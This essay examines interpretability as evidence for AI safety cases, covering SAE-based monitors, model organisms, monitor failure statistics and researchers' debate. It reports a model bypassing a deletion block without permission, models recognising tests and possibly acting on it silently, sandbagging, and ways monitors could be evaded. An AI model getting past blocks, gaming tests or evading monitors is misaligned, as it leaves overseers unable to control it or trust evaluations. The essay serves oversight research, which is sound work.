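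In another task, Opus 5 used a workaround without asking permission after a policy blocked it from deleting rows in a company database. The descriptions from just before it acted suggested that it wrongly believed the user had already approved. An engineer would respond differently to this than to deliberate disobedience, for example by requiring the software to check for approval independently of the model.

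These readings are useful hypotheses, but the examples include no intervention to test them. If researchers suppressed the representation of a lenient grader and Opus 5 then mentioned the overlap, the explanation would be much more convincing.

The researchers ran the method on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it also could not reveal problems that monitoring had missed. Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations, came from earlier versions of the model. Claude grouped the findings into themes before people reviewed them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a previous card, warns that when evaluators come largely from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

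### How much weight does this evidence carry?

Anthropic mostly uses internal evidence to check whether its behavioural tests are reliable. The Opus 5 card puts its analysis of this evidence in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, alongside a search for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards.

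In this role, internal evidence helps fill a gap left by behavioural tests. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found that the model mentioned it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs of one evaluation. When the institute showed the model real data from that setting beside artificial reproductions and asked which was real, the model was right 95% of the time. The institute said it could not be confident that good results in its tests reflected how the model behaves in real use, because the model might recognise a test and act on this without mentioning it.

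Anthropic changed its official risk assessment in the summer of 2026 because of model behaviour. In July, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". By September it had raised the rating to "low", which the Mythos 5.1 card attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, later the same month, kept the rating at "low".

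Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the fuller argument as a series of numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four further claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the particular training processes used, and the alignment assessment. Internal analyses can contribute to the alignment assessment as part of a larger body of tests. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

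The claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" where an aviation engineer would expect a failure rate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a card from November 2026, thezvi complains that decisions about risk categories are still ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. The internal analyses don't yet provide rates either, so they can't turn these judgements into numbers.

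Full safety cases for these risks are new. In a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic said it had never prepared a complete case of this kind before and knew of none from other developers. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophe. Much of that information concerned how the company used its models, which no analysis of neurons could have revealed.

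OpenAI has emphasised a different method, chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In August 2026, the company described expanding its use of this method. Written reasoning is easier to understand than a list of features, but monitoring it can't detect anything the model leaves unwritten. The method may also become less reliable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

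### A safety case built on features

In 2024, Anthropic sketched what a safety case based mainly on interpretability might look like. It imagined a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and also to sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to prevent one. The developers would have to support two main claims:

- The model cannot sabotage the organisation's work or undermine oversight without activating features that the developers monitor.
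- The model cannot adjust its apparent abilities or motives to whether it is being tested without the developers catching it.

To support the claim about sabotage, the developers would train SAEs on every layer and list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret plans. They would then use a weaker, more trusted model to help find matching features and sort them by how alarming they were. If one of the most alarming features became active, the system would end the session. If this happened more than a handful of times, the company would withdraw the model.

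For the claim about testing, the developers would run each evaluation twice, telling the model once that it was taking a test and once that it was talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. They would also steer features related to truth so that the model acted as if it believed what it had been told. If its abilities and behavior were the same in both versions, it was probably not adjusting them for tests.

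The developers would need evidence that they could detect a dangerous model from their chosen features. In the sketch, they build three "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of the alarming features must be active every time one of these models misbehaves and inactive in harmless situations. Switching those features off must also stop the harmful behaviour. In a separate contest, one team tries to build a dangerous model that evades the whole procedure.

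Even if three model organisms were a random selection of all dangerous models, catching all three would show, with 95% confidence, only that the procedure catches at least 37% of such models. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, the developers would need to test about 300 without a miss. Model organisms also aren't a random selection, because researchers build the kinds they can think of.

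Anthropic lists several further assumptions that might fail:

- The alarming features must be rare in harmless use. A feature for planning harm might be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels.
- Features must keep their meaning throughout a long task, even if the model's representations change as it works.
- Steering must convince the model without producing such unusual activations that it notices or behaves abnormally.
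- The SAEs must not have missed a feature that matters.

To deal with missing features, the sketch suggests estimating how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden harmful behaviour, and how many examples of a concept an SAE needs to learn a feature for it. If, to use invented numbers, 250 examples could plant the behaviour but the SAE needed 1,000 to learn the feature, the model could acquire a dangerous behaviour that the SAE would miss even after one pass through all the training data. Anthropic acknowledges that the real numbers might make this approach impractical.

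The sketch also requires developers to keep the features out of training, so that they remain an independent check. If developers rewarded the model for keeping a "deception" feature inactive, it might learn to deceive without activating the feature. The drawback is that developers can't use the features to improve the model.

Anthropic says that none of its three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage, including the two that do not rely mainly on interpretability. It also says that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but it leaves the figures to future evidence. Specialists in conventional safety engineering have also criticised AI developers' arguments. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the limits of current safety cases for alignment, using the example of a model that behaves well only to avoid correction.

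### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The three verification tasks help show where internal evidence could fit in a safety case: checking that the requirements are right (intent), that the system meets them (correctness), and that everything else in the system is harmless (innocuity).

| Finding | Intent | Correctness | Innocuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a concept from the activations | May reveal a hazard that nobody listed | Shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it | Adds little |
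| Changing the concept changes the output | May show that the network relies on something unsuitable | Supports a claim about how the network reaches its answer in the cases tested | Adds little, because other routes may exist |
| A harmful concept causes harmful behaviour | Shows a hazard that the requirements must cover | Shows a failure if a requirement forbids the behaviour | Defeats the claim |
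| A search finds no harmful concept | Adds little | Adds little | Supports the claim as far as the search had coverage |

Internal evidence may currently be most useful for assessing a model's intent. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gave developers reason to require that a model behave well when it represents a situation as real, and to build more realistic tests. An investigator needs only one good example to discover a hazard, so an incomplete method can still be valuable.

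Positive findings are much stronger evidence about innocuity than negative ones. Suppose a developer claims that a model contains no mechanism that leaks passwords. If investigators find one and confirm by intervention that it causes leaks, the claim is false, even if they have examined only 1% of the model. But the claim is barely better supported if they examine that 1% and find nothing.

The value of a negative finding depends on the chance that the search would have found the problem if it existed. Suppose that the developer starts with 90% confidence that a model has no dangerous fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the confidence rises as follows. The last column uses the earlier formula for a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 uses:

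| Chance that the search would find a fault | Confidence after finding nothing | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | About 750 |
| 10% | 90.9% | About 640 |
| 50% | 94.7% | About 54 |
| 90% | 98.9% | None |

A good search could therefore replace a lot of testing. For a limit of 1 in a billion, each number of trials is about a million times larger, so a search with a 50% chance of success would cut the trials needed from about 750 million to about 54 million.

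Nobody knows which row applies to a large language model. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they had found less than a tenth of the features in the layer of Claude 3 Sonnet they studied. If so, even the second row would be too optimistic for a fault that depended on one typical feature in that layer. The auditing game gives a more direct estimate because it measures whether people find a known fault, but researchers would have to repeat it with many kinds of fault.

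### A monitor that misses 1%

Some of the same concepts can serve as monitors while a model is in use. Suppose a model receives a million harmful requests and helps with 10,000 of them. A monitor reads its activations and detects 99% of harmful requests. It seems that only 100 harmful answers should get through.

As with the guard on the driving network, this is right only if the monitor is as good at detecting the requests the model gets wrong as it is at detecting the others. Suppose that 990,000 of the requests are plainly worded and 10,000 are disguised, and that the monitor catches every plain request and misses every disguised one. It still detects 99% overall. Its benefit depends on which requests the model helps with:

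| Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Answers that get past the monitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2-fold |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

In the first row, the model helps with 1% of each kind of request, so its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. In the last row, the monitor misses exactly the requests that the model gets wrong.

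A model's safety training and a monitor that reads its activations will probably fail on some of the same requests. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may help with a disguised one because it fails to represent the request as dangerous. A monitor that checks the same activations for "danger" will then miss it too. A monitor that uses a separate model to read the text may do better, although a clever disguise could fool both models.

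Engineers could measure how often the monitor misses the model's failures by collecting cases where the model fails and counting how many the monitor catches. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of failures, they would need about 300 failures, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, collecting 300 failures would take about 3 million uses.

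That is also the number of trials needed to show directly, by the 3/p rule, that the model and monitor together fail less than once in a million uses. So measuring the overlap in ordinary use takes as much testing as testing the two together as a single system. Engineers can save time by provoking failures deliberately, but they then need evidence that these failures resemble those that would occur in use.

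### What should developers expect from interpretability?

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the long-term aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He writes that Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He thinks recent breakthroughs have given the field a real chance, but worries that AI is advancing faster.

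Detecting most problems would be a major advance for audits. For a safety case, much would depend on the share of problems detected. In the earlier example, a search that would find a fault 90% of the time reduced the probability of a dangerous fault from 10% to about 1%. That might justify a limited release with other safeguards, but not relying on the model alone where a failure could kill many people.

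In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argues that neither internal methods nor behavioural tests are likely to provide high reliability for very capable systems. He concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods. Interpretability is worth including because it may fail in different ways from the others, though the monitor example shows how much depends on whether it does.

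In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes that researchers start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might work and measure success on a concrete task. This favours tools such as probes, whose error rates engineers can measure. But a method could succeed on every available task and still fail on a new kind of problem that nobody has built a test for.

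In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour we should not expect to reduce to simple mechanisms, and that years of work have produced little of practical use. They would rather study broad patterns of activity and use them to control models. Audits since then weaken the claim about practical use, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiment changed how that model's behavioural results should be read. But the experiment used directions spread over a whole layer and did not require explaining individual neurons or circuits, so it fits fairly well with the approach they recommend.

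Leo Gao, who studies interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues, in part, that researchers who know why a model behaves as it does have better grounds for predicting its behavior in unfamiliar situations than researchers who know only that a method has worked so far. Engineers justify their confidence in aircraft software in much the same way. Gao's critics mostly accept that such understanding would be valuable, but disagree about whether it can be achieved in time.

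The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, even though developers can't yet tell how much their methods miss.
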